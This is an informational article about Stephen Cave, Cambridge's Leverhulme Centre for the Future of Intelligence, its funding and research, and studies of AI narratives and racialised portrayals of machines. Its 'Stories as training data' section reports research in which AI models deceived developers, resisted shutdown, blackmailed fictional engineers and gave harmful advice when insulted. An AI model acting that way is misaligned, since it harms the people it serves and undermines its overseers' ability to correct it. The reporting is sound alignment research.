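# Stephen Cave and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

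## The centre's founding and Cave's posts there

Stephen Cave is a philosopher and former British diplomat who has helped to run the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), a research centre at the University of Cambridge, since 2016. Philosophers, computer scientists, social scientists and literary scholars there study the nature, future and social effects of artificial intelligence (AI). Cave was CFI's first executive director and is now its academic director. He also co-directs the Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH), the Cambridge institute that houses the centre. He researches the ethics of AI and the stories people tell about intelligent machines. With Kanta Dihal he wrote "The Whiteness of AI" (2020), an article about race in portrayals of such machines.

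### The grant and the launch

The University of Cambridge (2015) announced the new centre on 3 December 2015, along with a £10 million grant for it from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research. CFI was one of four centres to come out of the Trust's competition for "bold, disruptive thinking", according to Trinity College, Cambridge's *Pioneering intelligent futures*.

The proposal grew out of an older Cambridge body, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats to humanity's future such as war, disease and climate change. CSER's executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, developed the proposal with support from the university's humanities research centre. In *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) said the proposal had the long-term safe and beneficial development of AI "at its core".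 But he wanted a broader remit than CSER's, which in AI covered catastrophe and superintelligence (machines far more capable than people). He gave lethal autonomous weapons as an example of a nearer-term problem.

The field was small at the time. Ó hÉigeartaigh traced the centre's agenda to a conference held in Puerto Rico that January by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology. He also credited a separate $10 million grants programme from Elon Musk with boosting the field. The Leverhulme money would last ten years and pay for about ten new postdoctoral posts, so that a good researcher could expect a career in the subject.

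Cambridge led the collaboration, with the philosopher Huw Price as director and Zoubin Ghahramani, a professor of information engineering, as deputy. The leads at the partner universities were Nick Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley.

CFI opened on 19 October 2016 with seven projects in a first phase of three years. The University of Cambridge's launch report, *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, names four of them: science and values, policy for responsible innovation, possible rules for autonomous weapons, and trust and transparency. Adrian Weller, a machine-learning researcher, led the trust and transparency project. The list soon grew, and Price, in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, counted ten projects, each with its own academic leader, on subjects from aligning AI with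 human values to the narratives people bring to their thinking about AI.

### Hawking's speech

The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the opening address. He said that people spend a great deal of time studying history, which is "mostly the history of stupidity", so studying the future of intelligence was a welcome change.

Hawking's first serious claim was that there is "no deep difference" between what a biological brain can achieve and what a computer can. He inferred that computers can, in theory, emulate human intelligence and exceed it. Emulation follows directly, but exceeding human intelligence needs another premise, since a machine that can do everything a brain does might do no more than that. The University of Cambridge supplied one in its report of the evening, saying that a machine would be free of biological limits such as small memory and slow biochemical processing. Hawking set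 no date, but he cited self-driving cars, a computer's victory at Go and the enormous sums then going into the technology as signs of progress.

He was hopeful about AI's benefits, but promised less than the headlines suggested. He said nobody can predict what people might achieve once AI amplifies their minds, but "perhaps" they could undo some of the damage that industrialisation had done to nature. He described eradicating disease and poverty as an intention, saying that "surely we will aim to" do it. He also said that success in creating AI could be the biggest event in the history of civilisation.

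Hawking went on to say that it could also be the last, and listed the dangers. AI would bring powerful autonomous weapons, "new ways for the few to oppress the many" and "great disruption to our economy". In the future it could also develop "a will of its own" that conflicted with the human will. The first three dangers were close at hand in 2016, or could be extrapolated from developments that were. The fourth would require a kind of machine that nobody had built. Hawking named all four within four sentences and distinguished them only by his verbs, using "will" for the nearer dangers and "could" for the machine with its own will.

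That mixture was deliberate policy at CFI. In its launch notice, the University of Cambridge (2016) called CFI the first centre of its kind to examine "both risks and benefits, short and long term". Cave later researched how the two time scales relate, but the decision to house them together predates his arrival and appears in Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2015 announcement.

Hawking ended by saying that powerful AI will prove "either the best, or the worst thing" in human history, a line newspapers and fundraisers have repeated since. He gave no argument for ruling out an outcome in between. Ten months earlier, in Cambridge's announcement of the grant, he had said only that it was "likely to be" one or the other.

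### Price, Cave and Adams

Price was the senior figure at the start. By the launch his title had changed from director to academic director, and the University of Cambridge's philosophy faculty (2016) said he would lead the centre. The executive director was a separate post. Ó hÉigeartaigh had called filling it the "first priority" and expected the new person to start in October 2016.

Cave's employment at Cambridge began sooner, on 4 July 2016, according to *Artificial Intelligence governance, ethics, and foresight*, a case study that the university submitted to the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment of British university research. The university must have decided to appoint him somewhat earlier.

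Cave had an unusual career for an academic manager. According to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Stephen Cave*, his official biography, he took a doctorate in philosophy at Cambridge, spent nearly a decade in the Foreign Office as a policy adviser and diplomat, and then returned to writing and academia. His book *Immortality* appeared in 2012, and he has written on philosophy and science for the *Financial Times*, the *Guardian* and the *New York Times*. A philosopher who had worked in government had clear appeal for a centre that wanted what Price called "strong links to technologists and the policy world".

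The date when Price's post passed to Cave is less clear. Price was still academic director in the 2021 case study. Cambridge's press release announcing a new grant in February 2022 called Cave "Director of LCFI" (the L stands for Leverhulme), and a job advertisement from early 2023 also refers to a single director. *Stephen Cave*, an author page published by the Swedish publisher Bokförlaget Stolpe after ITH was founded, gives his title as academic director. Cave probably held both posts from about 2021 or 2022. However, "Director" may have been loose shorthand for executive director, in which case he took over Price's post later.

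ITH opened on 21 November 2023 with Cave as its director. It brought together three existing centres: CFI, CSER and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, which develops AI systems as well as studying them. In the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, published that day, Cave drew on history to argue for the institute. Earlier waves of technology had made people richer and more numerous, he said, but the last industrial revolution had also fuelled communism, fascism and colonial expansion. He wanted research on worst cases to begin early enough to prevent them, and he warned that governments would risk "regulating redundant technology" if they did not understand where AI was heading.

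In 2026 different people again held CFI's two leading posts. Rachel Adams, founder and chief executive of the Global Centre on AI Governance, became executive director and research professor, while Cave remained academic director. The Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH) announced in an undated notice that she was "starting this week". The news was public by early July. By then Cave, previously ITH's sole head, was its co-director.

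### What the executive director did

As executive director, Cave oversaw a team of researchers across five programmes, according to *Stephen Cave*, an XPRIZE biography from his years in the post. He also brought in money, leading the Cambridge half of a large joint project with the University of Bonn. The best evidence about him personally concerns his dealings with government.

In 2017 and 2018 the British government was setting up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body on data and AI. Cora Govett, a deputy director in the department responsible, wrote in a testimonial for Cambridge's case study that CFI, "and Stephen Cave especially", had given her team critical help in establishing the need for the body, and that Cave had "heavily shaped" its early programme of work. Cambridge gathered such letters to score well in an assessment that affects its funding, so they are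 likely to be favourable. But Govett was in a position to know what Cave had done, and she described his role specifically.

The rest of the case study supports claims about the centre more than claims about Cave. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee took up Price's suggestion of a governance body. The head of the Nuffield Foundation, a charity that funds social research, recalled that a talk by "the Director of the LCFI" had helped shape the remit of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on data and AI. The centre had two directors at the time, so this could refer to either. In Singapore, the prime minister's office confirmed the influence of a 2018 workshop, but attributed it to CFI's team as a whole.

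The University of Cambridge's claim that CFI influenced OpenAI's Charter deserves more doubt. In February 2018 CFI hosted a workshop in Oxford on AI and security, with people from Google, Microsoft, DeepMind and OpenAI. Two months later OpenAI published the Charter, which warns against competitive races in AI development. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had just written a prize-winning paper on the dangers of such races. Cambridge counted the Charter as a result of the workshop and of other contacts with OpenAI, but its only evidence is the paper and the Charter. No letter from OpenAI supports the claim, and people outside CFI also worried about races. The influence is plausible but unproven, and Cave's own part in it is even less certain.

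The same caution applies to the centre's intellectual direction. CFI was announced in 2015 with talk of human-level machines, and has since moved a long way towards work on justice, gender, race and culture. Cave was in charge for most of that time and wrote some of the best-known papers. But the founders had asked for a broad remit before they hired him, and each project's academic leader made their own choices.

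### The research programmes

The early projects became five programmes. AI: Futures and Responsibility, which Ó hÉigeartaigh directs, is a joint programme with CSER on the long-lasting or extreme effects AI might have and on policies that could reduce the risks. It is the closest of the five to what the founders described in 2015.

The Kinds of Intelligence programme compares machine minds with those of people and animals. Marta Halina, a philosopher of cognitive science, was its first director, and the psychologist Lucy Cheke directed it later. John Burden and Henry Shevlin now co-direct it, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Kinds of intelligence*. The programme is best known for the Animal-AI Olympics of 2019, a competition in which developers entered their systems in tests of animal cognition. The organisers published the abilities they would test and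 the arena they would use, but not the specific tasks, so entrants could not simply train their systems on those tasks.

AI: Narratives and Justice is the programme closest to Cave's research. Its first project, with the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, studied how stories about intelligent machines affect research, public reception and regulation in the English-speaking West. A second, Global AI Narratives, extended this work to other regions, and further projects covered gender, the history of AI and its colonial inheritance. The remaining two programmes are AI: Trust and Society, which covers subjects such as algorithmic transparency, and Philosophy and Ethics of AI.

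CFI began teaching later. By November 2023 its part-time master's course in AI ethics and society was entering its fourth year, with students from most of the large technology companies as well as from city councils and the National Health Service. A second master's degree, in the ethics of AI, data and algorithms, had just begun.

### Money and independence

Price described the Leverhulme award as a ten-year grant, and in 2021 it still made up the majority of CFI's funding. Counted from the launch, the ten years ran out in October 2026. The grants that followed it were smaller, and each paid for a particular piece of work:

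| Funder | Work at CFI | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton World Charity Foundation | Halina's research on creativity in machines and animals | $214,733 | 2018–2019 |
| Templeton World Charity Foundation and DeepMind | Global AI Narratives | not published | 2018–2021 |
| Stiftung Mercator | "Desirable Digitalisation", with Bonn | €1.9 million of a €3.8 million award | from 2022 |

The Nuffield Foundation and the Wellcome Trust have also paid for research there. Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation, funded a project on building ethical principles into AI development, which Cave led with the Bonn philosopher Markus Gabriel (University of Bonn, 2022). None of these grants could replace an income of £1 million a year for the centre as a whole. On its fundraising page for CFI, *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, the University of Cambridge names no successor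 to the Leverhulme grant and invites donors and companies to become partners. Oxford, a partner at the launch and still one in early 2023, is not on the page's list of partner universities.

DeepMind is the one AI company in the table. It belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and it has had another tie to CFI through Shanahan, who for a time combined his chair at Imperial with a post as a senior research scientist at DeepMind. (A later unrestricted grant from Google to Cambridge went to the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, CFI's neighbour in ITH.)

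People disagreed in those years about whether ethicists should accept such money. In *How Big Tech funds the debate on AI ethics*, written for the *New Statesman*, Williams (2019) examined not CFI but Oxford, which had received at least £17 million from Google. He found two papers on holding algorithms to account whose authors had not acknowledged DeepMind's funding of their work. Lina Dencik of Cardiff University told him that company grants create "a level of dependency" when academics are under pressure to find outside money. He also quoted the Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler, who said a university gives up its central role when a firm pays it to study the ethics of that firm's core business. Oxford replied that little of the money at the institute concerned came from business and that the researchers had published work critical of the industry. Google said the academics it funds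 often publish research it disagrees with, and DeepMind called its gifts unrestricted.

CFI fares fairly well against those objections. It names DeepMind as a funder on its *AI: Narratives and Justice* page, so the complaint about disclosure does not apply. Benkler's objection applies only loosely, because Global AI Narratives studied stories and not DeepMind's products. It still applies a little, because CFI's *Global AI Narratives* page justifies the project on the ground that public perceptions affect how AI is "developed, adopted, and regulated", and an AI company has an obvious interest in all three. The best answer to Dencik's worry about dependency was the Leverhulme grant, which meant that no company could be paying for more than a minor part of the centre. That answer gets weaker as the grant ends and CFI looks to companies for support.

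## Stories about intelligent machines and their effects

Much of Cave's own research at CFI concerns AI narratives. *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, the Royal Society's 2018 report of a joint project with CFI, uses the literary theorist Mieke Bal's definition of a narrative as an "ensemble of texts, images, spectacles, events and cultural artefacts" that tells a story. An AI narrative is a story about any machine to which people ascribe intelligence, and it need not be true or plausible. Examples include the Greek legend of Talos, a bronze giant who threw stones at pirates off Crete, and a newspaper report on a medical algorithm.

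An imaginary is a picture of a possible future that a society or group comes to share, partly through such stories. While *The Terminator* is a narrative, the common expectation that a powerful machine would turn on its makers is an imaginary, which people can hold without having seen the film.

A forecast differs from both because it states what will happen, ideally with a date and a probability, so that events can prove it wrong. *Terminator 2* sets the machines' nuclear attack in August 1997, but people didn't think less of the film when no attack came. Hype exaggerates what a technology can do, or how soon, and usually comes from people who gain from the enthusiasm. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, promised nuclear power "too cheap to meter", and people still cited this decades later as an example of an inflated claim. The categories overlap, since Strauss's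 promise was also a forecast and later became part of a story about scientists who promise too much.

### Four hopes and four fears

In a 2019 article, "Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality", Cave and Dihal identified four hopes that they thought these stories had in common, and matched each with a fear it can turn into.

People hope that AI will keep them alive and healthy for much longer (immortality), but in pursuing this they may become more machine than human (inhumanity). They hope that machines will take over drudgery (ease), but fear that machines will take their jobs too (obsolescence). They hope that AI will entertain them and keep them company in their free time (gratification), but they may come to prefer machines to one another (alienation). They also hope that AI will give them the military power to protect this way of life (dominance), but the machines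 may turn on their owners (uprising).

Cave and Dihal thought the hopes "contain inherent instabilities", because whatever fulfils a hope also makes the matching disaster possible. Dihal has explained in a lecture that people want machines that can do human things, but the human qualities a machine needs for the job also give it the autonomy to refuse. This explains uprising well but obsolescence badly, since a perfectly obedient machine can still put people out of work.

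The scheme came from a survey of about 300 fictional and non-fictional works and describes narratives in the English-speaking West. It is an interpretation of those works and does not measure how common each theme is. In *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (2022), Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues used a more formal method. They worked with critics and writers to pick 115 fictional AI systems by three stated criteria, then described them by nine elements. But one of the criteria was diversity, so their sample does not show what is typical either.

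Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013) illustrates Cave and Dihal's pairing of gratification with alienation. Theodore, a lonely man who writes other people's personal letters, buys an operating system that names itself Samantha. She is funny, attentive and always available, and he falls in love with her. The same qualities lead to alienation. His wife, signing their divorce papers, accuses him of wanting a partner without the trouble of a real one. Samantha then admits that she is talking to 8,316 other people and is in love with 641 of them, and she eventually leaves. This is close to Dihal's explanation, because Theodore could only love a machine with a mind of its own, and such a machine could also leave him. The film does not end in alienation, though, since the last scene shows him sitting on a roof beside a human friend.

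Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) fits Cave and Dihal's scheme badly. Its machines are digital animals that learn as children do, and their owners spend years raising them. When the company that made them fails and their virtual world goes out of use, the owners have to find the money to move them elsewhere. One firm offers to pay, but it wants to turn the animals into sexual partners. The category of gratification explains why people bought the animals, but after that the danger is to the machines, and the owners have to work out what they owe them. The scheme has no place for this question because all eight categories concern what machines might do for or to people.

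Iain M. Banks's Culture novels are a smaller problem. In them, benevolent machines called Minds run a society where most of the hopes have come true and stayed true.

Chiang and Banks write in English, while Stanisław Lem wrote *Golem XIV* in Polish. In it, the US military builds a supercomputer to help it win wars, but the machine stops cooperating because it finds war illogical. The hope of dominance fails, but there is no uprising, and Golem gives lectures instead. According to the Royal Society, Japanese fiction also differs, showing AI less often as a servant and more often as a friend or tool. The British press illustrates articles on AI with the Terminator, while the usual figure in Japan is Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat.

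Cave and Dihal knew that their material was Western. *AI Narratives* (2020), which they edited with the literary scholar Sarah Dillon, mainly extended the work to earlier periods, with chapters on artificial voices in the eighteenth century and on Victorian fiction. Dihal wrote about slavery and revolt, and Cave about uploading minds to computers, a version of the hope for immortality. In *Imagining AI* (2023), Cave and Dihal collected work on how people in other parts of the world see intelligent machines, the subject of CFI's Global AI Narratives project. Cases like Golem and Doraemon would count heavily against the 2019 scheme if it were meant to describe what people in general want from machines, but they don't refute it as an account of stories in the English-speaking West.

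### What the British public thought

*Scary Robots* (2019), by Cave, Kate Coughlan of the BBC, and Dihal, reported a survey of how people in the UK responded to the eight hopes and fears. The market research agency GfK ran the online panel for the BBC, and the researchers weighted the 1,078 responses to match the population.

Of the survey's respondents, 85% had heard of AI, and the rest answered no further questions. When asked how they would describe AI to a friend, 622 people replied. Of these replies, 42% gave a plausible definition and 25% mentioned robots. Unprompted, 7.7% of respondents expressed anxiety, some in a single word such as "creepy".

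Respondents then read a short definition of AI and eight unlabelled one-sentence scenarios in random order. They said whether they had come across each scenario, how they felt about it on a scale from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and how likely they thought it was to come true. In the table, scores of 8 to 10 count as excited or likely, and scores of 1 to 3 count as concerned.

| Scenario | Had heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
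|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| Ease | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Gratification | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Alienation | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Dominance | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |

Only ease and immortality produced more excitement than concern. Surprisingly, nearly three times as many people were concerned as excited about gratification, although its scenario, that AI "might become the perfect friend", contained nothing negative. Cave and colleagues took this as support for the pairs, because they thought respondents saw through the cheerful wording to the same situation that produces alienation. That is possible, but people may have disliked the idea of a machine friend. Recognition of the two halves of each pair was also similar, except for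 dominance and uprising, which were 14 points apart.

The obsolescence figures need care because the scenario mistakenly mentioned relationships and socialising as well as jobs, so it overlapped with alienation. The average score for gratification was 6 out of 10, slightly on the excited side, which is hard to reconcile with the percentages. Many people must have given middling answers, which the headline percentages leave out.

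The survey ended by asking whether respondents felt able to influence how AI develops, and 61.8% said no. One asked, "Who is going to ask me?" Some blamed companies or politicians, and others thought the technology would advance whatever anyone did.

In November 2024 the research organisation NatCen surveyed UK adults for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, and the Ada Lovelace Institute published the results in *How do people feel about AI* (2025). According to NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, it used a probability-based panel, a sounder method than asking members of a market research panel to volunteer. Of 3,513 respondents, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2022, as Say (2025) reported in *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI*. These results can't be used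 to measure a change in opinion since the 2019 survey, because that survey asked about stories and this one asked about particular uses of AI, such as in policing or health care. But the findings are consistent, since people who feel that they have no influence over a technology have a reason to want the government to regulate it.

Other recent polls suggest the economic fears are still strong. In the Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK thinks about AI*, 39% of adults saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20% as an opportunity. A King's College London survey, covered in ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*, found real concern about jobs and two-thirds support for closely regulating AI companies, even if it slowed development. In 2019, obsolescence was already the best-known scenario, and no other caused more concern.

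### Evidence that the stories have effects

Cave and his collaborators study stories about intelligent machines partly because they think the stories affect what happens with AI. The Royal Society made this claim in 2018, saying that narratives about AI influence "its research, reception and regulation". These are separate claims about developers, the public and regulators.

The evidence came from four workshops with more than 150 experts, and the project team said that the report was not a systematic review. The team also listed research that was still needed, including studies of AI in the media and a large survey of how science fiction affects AI researchers. So the report states a hypothesis well, although its summary presents the "real world effects" of narratives as fact.

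Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard studied what AI researchers read, and their early results suggested that science fiction had significantly influenced the field. This is the most direct evidence in the report, but a researcher who remembers an inspiring novel might have gone into AI without it. Beth Singler, an anthropologist on the project, went further in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, saying that most AI narratives are by and for young white men and that this "directly influences AI researchers and the research they do". She may be right, but testing her claim would require comparing researchers who grew up on different stories, or on none.

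Cave later worked on a narrower question, whether films discourage women from joining the field. Cave, Dihal and colleagues, in *Who makes AI?* (2023), started from 1,413 films from 1920 to 2020 that had earned a lot of money or won prizes. Of these, 142 featured AI and 86 showed or mentioned someone who made it. The makers numbered 116:

| Makers of AI in film | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 88 | 7 |
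| Robots, aliens, animals and AIs | 10 | 1 |
| Corporations, by the sex of their leader | 9 | 1 |
| Total | 107 (92%) | 9 (8%) |

The earliest woman counted among the makers of intelligent machines is Frau Farbissina in *Austin Powers* (1997). The only female head of a corporation is an emoji character. The films present 38 of the makers as geniuses, 37 of them male. Women directed two of the 142 films, both with male co-directors.

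These counts are the most reliable numbers in Cave's work on narratives, because the researchers stated how they chose the films and anyone can check the characters. The team also pointed out that AI makers on screen are even more male than the real AI workforce, which is 78% male, but that comparison is weaker because it sets a century of films against a recent workforce.

The counts don't measure how films affect viewers, so Cave and colleagues relied on other people's research for that. In one study, 63% of women working in science and technology called Dana Scully, the scientist in *The X-Files*, a role model. However, 21st Century Fox, whose studio made *The X-Files*, co-published the study, and the 63% figure excludes women who had stayed out of science. Better evidence comes from the psychologist Lin Bian and colleagues, who found that women lose interest in fields that prize brilliance.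 If films teach girls that AI is for geniuses and that geniuses are men, they could put girls off the field. Each step is reasonable, but nobody in the study tested the steps together. The team developed the argument further in a chapter of *Feminist AI* (2023), which Cave co-edited.

Experts believe that people who know little about AI get their expectations of it from stories. Specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* named science fiction as the strongest influence on public opinion and *The Terminator* as the usual example, though they were guessing about other people.

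The 2019 survey gives mixed support to the idea that stories shape how people see AI. Men were more likely than women to have heard of the immortality, dominance and uprising stories, which Cave and colleagues linked to science fiction's long history of writing for boys. But only 14 people mentioned fiction when they described AI, though the survey had not asked where their ideas came from. Class differences also counted against the idea. British tabloids often put the Terminator beside quite harmless AI news, yet 38.7% of people with lower incomes and less education were aware of the uprising story, compared with 47.1% of better-off people, a result the researchers called surprising.

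A later government survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, is harder to reconcile with the claim. It reported that the public grew more pessimistic about AI as its understanding and experience increased, and that "scary" was still one of the words people commonly used. If the fear came mainly from films filling a gap in people's knowledge, it should have shrunk as they learned more. Stories probably give people some of the words and pictures they use for AI, but how much they change attitudes is still unknown. The obvious experiment is to give similar groups different stories and compare their answers. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal recommended research of that kind in 2019.

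The Royal Society warned that false fears could lead regulators to stifle useful technology, and that false hopes could lead to neglect or a bubble. It argued mostly by analogy with nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate change, using the recollections of people who had taken part in those debates. Some participants, however, thought that frightening stories about nuclear power had helped, because they led engineers to take safety seriously. It is also hard to separate the effects of those stories from the effects of Hiroshima and Chernobyl.

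There is little direct evidence that stories affect AI policy, and this is the least supported of the three claims. Dihal noted in *From Homer to HAL* that a US Navy report had cited Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which she found "slightly terrifying". The citation shows that a story reached an official document, but not that it shaped a rule. In 2018 a House of Lords committee wrote that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality", so its members had clearly noticed the stories and discounted them.

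### Stories as training data

In all three cases a person hears a story and then builds, buys or regulates differently. Stories can now also influence AI through its training data, a route that Cave and his colleagues did not describe in 2018. Developers train language models on enormous collections of text that include stories about AI. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) cites a finding by the journalist Alex Reisner that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA model were fiction. A model could therefore learn how an AI is supposed to behave from stories about badly behaved AIs.

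Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test. They trained four versions of a fairly small model from scratch and varied only what it read about AI. Then they put it in thousands of imaginary situations and offered it two actions, one of them "misaligned", such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The percentages show how often each version chose the misaligned action:

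| Training text | Questions with matching added documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

What a model read about AI clearly affected its choices. Adding bad examples had little effect, and none on questions the added documents did not cover. Adding good examples had by far the largest effect, and it lasted through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. After that training, the version with good examples chose badly 9% of the time and the ordinary one 34%, when both were instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest. The version with extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one after that training, which a simple theory of bad influence would not predict.

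Tice and colleagues acknowledged that two-way choices are a crude test and that they had the resources to train each version only once. The experiment is also limited as evidence about Cave's subject, because the added documents included research papers, news and lectures as well as science fiction. It shows the effect of text about AI in general, but not how much fiction contributes.

Anthropic has tested the effect of stories more directly. Its Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers in tests to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suspected that the models had learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. They trained models on new stories about AIs that behave well, and misbehaviour fell. The blackmail rate dropped from 65% to 19% in their strongest version, which combined such stories with documents about Anthropic's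 written principles for Claude. Stories can therefore improve a model's behaviour, but it is less certain that science fiction caused the misbehaviour, because the researchers did not train a model without science fiction and mainly blamed gaps in Anthropic's own safety training. Anthropic gave a simpler explanation in a public statement quoted by Euronews (2026), saying it believed the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil".

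Some researchers doubt that this matters much. Alexander Turner of Google DeepMind called the problem "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. Critics had told the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of an AI takeover, that publishing such scenarios might help bring them about. The group replied in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. Tice and colleagues, who based one of their test questions on *AI 2027*, found some support for both sides. Text about AI does shape a model, but adding more bad examples made little difference.

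Removing stories about evil robots from a model's training data would not be enough to stop it from learning harmful behavior from fiction. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories with only human characters. In 100 of them, a helpful person starts giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user insulted it, compared with 0.3% without that training. It gave none when the user stayed polite.

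## "The Whiteness of AI" and the replies to it

Cave and Dihal's work on stories about intelligent machines led them to argue, in *The Whiteness of AI* (2020), that people in the English-speaking West mostly picture these machines as White, and that this habit reflects racism and may strengthen it. They write "White" for the ethnicity and "white" for the colour. Much of the dispute about the article is over when people take a robot's white colour to mean that it is White.

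The central idea comes from the sociologist Joe Feagin, who coined the term "white racial frame" for the stereotypes, images and narratives that sustain a racial hierarchy with White people at the top. Cave and Dihal think that people who see the world through this frame also racialise machines, giving them the characteristics a society uses to tell races apart, such as skin colour, accent, dialect and supposed intelligence.

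### Seeing race in machines

The argument starts from the premise that people can see a machine as having a race. In *Robots and racism* (2018), Bartneck, Yogeeswaran and colleagues recoloured pictures of Nao, a small humanoid robot, to match the skin of Black and White people, and asked participants what race it was. Depending on the experiment, 53 to 70% named the race that matched the colour, and 7 to 20% chose "does not apply".

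Giving people a list of races prompts them to pick one, so their behaviour is better evidence than their answers. Bartneck and colleagues also used a "shooter bias" game, in which players see a figure holding a gun or a harmless object and must quickly decide whether to shoot. In 2002 psychologists had found that players were quicker to shoot an armed man if he was Black, and quicker to decide not to shoot an unarmed man if he was White. Bartneck and colleagues found a similar bias with robots.

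But their participants had answered questions about Black and White Americans before playing, which could have made them think about race. *Does Removing Stereotype Priming Remove Bias?* (Ogunyale, Bryant and Howard, 2018) reported a pilot study without such questions, in which the robot's skin colour made no significant difference to how people read its emotions.

In *Robots Can Be More Than Black And White* (2019), Addison, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck then repeated the shooting game without human figures and left every question about race to the end. The bias was still there, but it was small. The 106 players took 5 to 8 milliseconds longer to hold fire when an unarmed robot was dark, and they shot armed robots of both colours equally fast. When the researchers added brown robots and tested 312 new players, the bias disappeared, apart from a trace with one of the three robot models. Cave and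 Dihal cite this study as confirming the bias and do not mention that it disappeared. The sentence they quote from it summarises the 2018 results.

For *Robots Racialized in the Likeness of Marginalized Social Identities* (2018), Strait, Sánchez Ramos and colleagues compared YouTube comments on three lifelike female robots. They classed 42% of the comments on the Black robot as dehumanising, against 36% for the Asian robot and 18% for the White one. Cave and Dihal wrote that the Black and Asian robots both received over twice as many such comments as the White one, which slightly overstates the figure for the Asian robot. A bigger problem is that the study had only one robot of each race. The Black one, Bina48, is a talking head, and commenters may have disliked things about it other than its race.

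The colours in the 2018 shooting game were "pinkish" and "a deep brown", as CNN (2019) pointed out, while most real robots have white plastic shells. *All too White?* (2024) describes a test closer to the real case, in which 100 people judged black and white versions of three robots. Colour affected their unconscious associations but rarely their stated opinions. If people were seeing race, a more human-like shape should have increased the effect. It did not, and the researchers concluded that the stereotypes were probably about colour. So people do see race in robots with human skin tones, but it is much less certain that they see it in white plastic.

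A chatbot's apparent race has to come from its name, picture or language. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stereotypically Yours*, had 12 users of AI companions choose a race for a chatbot and talk to two versions of it. The researchers instructed one version to bring up its race and the other to have no race at all, yet some participants thought the second version played the chosen race better. People can evidently read race into quite neutral text, but the chosen race was on the screen throughout, so participants had a reason to look for it.

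Most of the 12 participants had never given their own companions a race. A Black user of Replika, an app whose companions have visible faces, said of his avatar's looks, "I don't consider it a racial thing." Cave and Dihal expect most White people to overlook the Whiteness of machines, but say it is never invisible in this way to people of colour. Only one of the 12 was White alone, so their indifference fits the theory badly, although the group was tiny and their avatars may not all have looked White.

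### How White the portrayals are

For their second premise, that most portrayals of AI are White, Cave and Dihal looked at robots, voice assistants and chatbots, stock images, and film and television.

"The Whiteness of AI" is right about the colour of robots. For *Do robots have race?* (2019), Sparrow, a philosopher who had worked on the 2018 shooting study, examined 125 humanoid robots in a research database. He found that 90 were wholly or mostly white and only three were mostly black or brown.

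Cave and Dihal quote the roboticist Laurel Riek and the philosopher Don Howard, who wrote that the vast majority of lifelike androids are "Asian or Caucasian in their features". This is evidence that Black androids are rare, but it does not show that most androids are White. Cave and Dihal limit their claim to the English-speaking West, which would exclude many Japanese androids, but they don't apply that limit to the quotation.

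For voice assistants, "The Whiteness of AI" relies partly on an anecdote from the sociologist Ruha Benjamin. A member of Apple's Siri team asked why the team was not working on African American English, and his boss replied that Apple's products were "for the premium market". Some designers clearly choose a White-sounding voice on purpose, but they could have a better reason than the one the boss gave. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025) reports that users preferred chatbots that used standard American English to those that used African American English or queer slang, though the latter could seem warmer. Wang and colleagues report that speakers of African American English also preferred the standard version, and that some participants called the imitations "a mockery".

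Wang and colleagues also had three language models answer personality questionnaires as people of various races. All three made Asian characters more submissive than White ones, so the models do reproduce racial stereotypes. But because every character had a stated race, the test can't show whether a model without instructions answers as a White person would.

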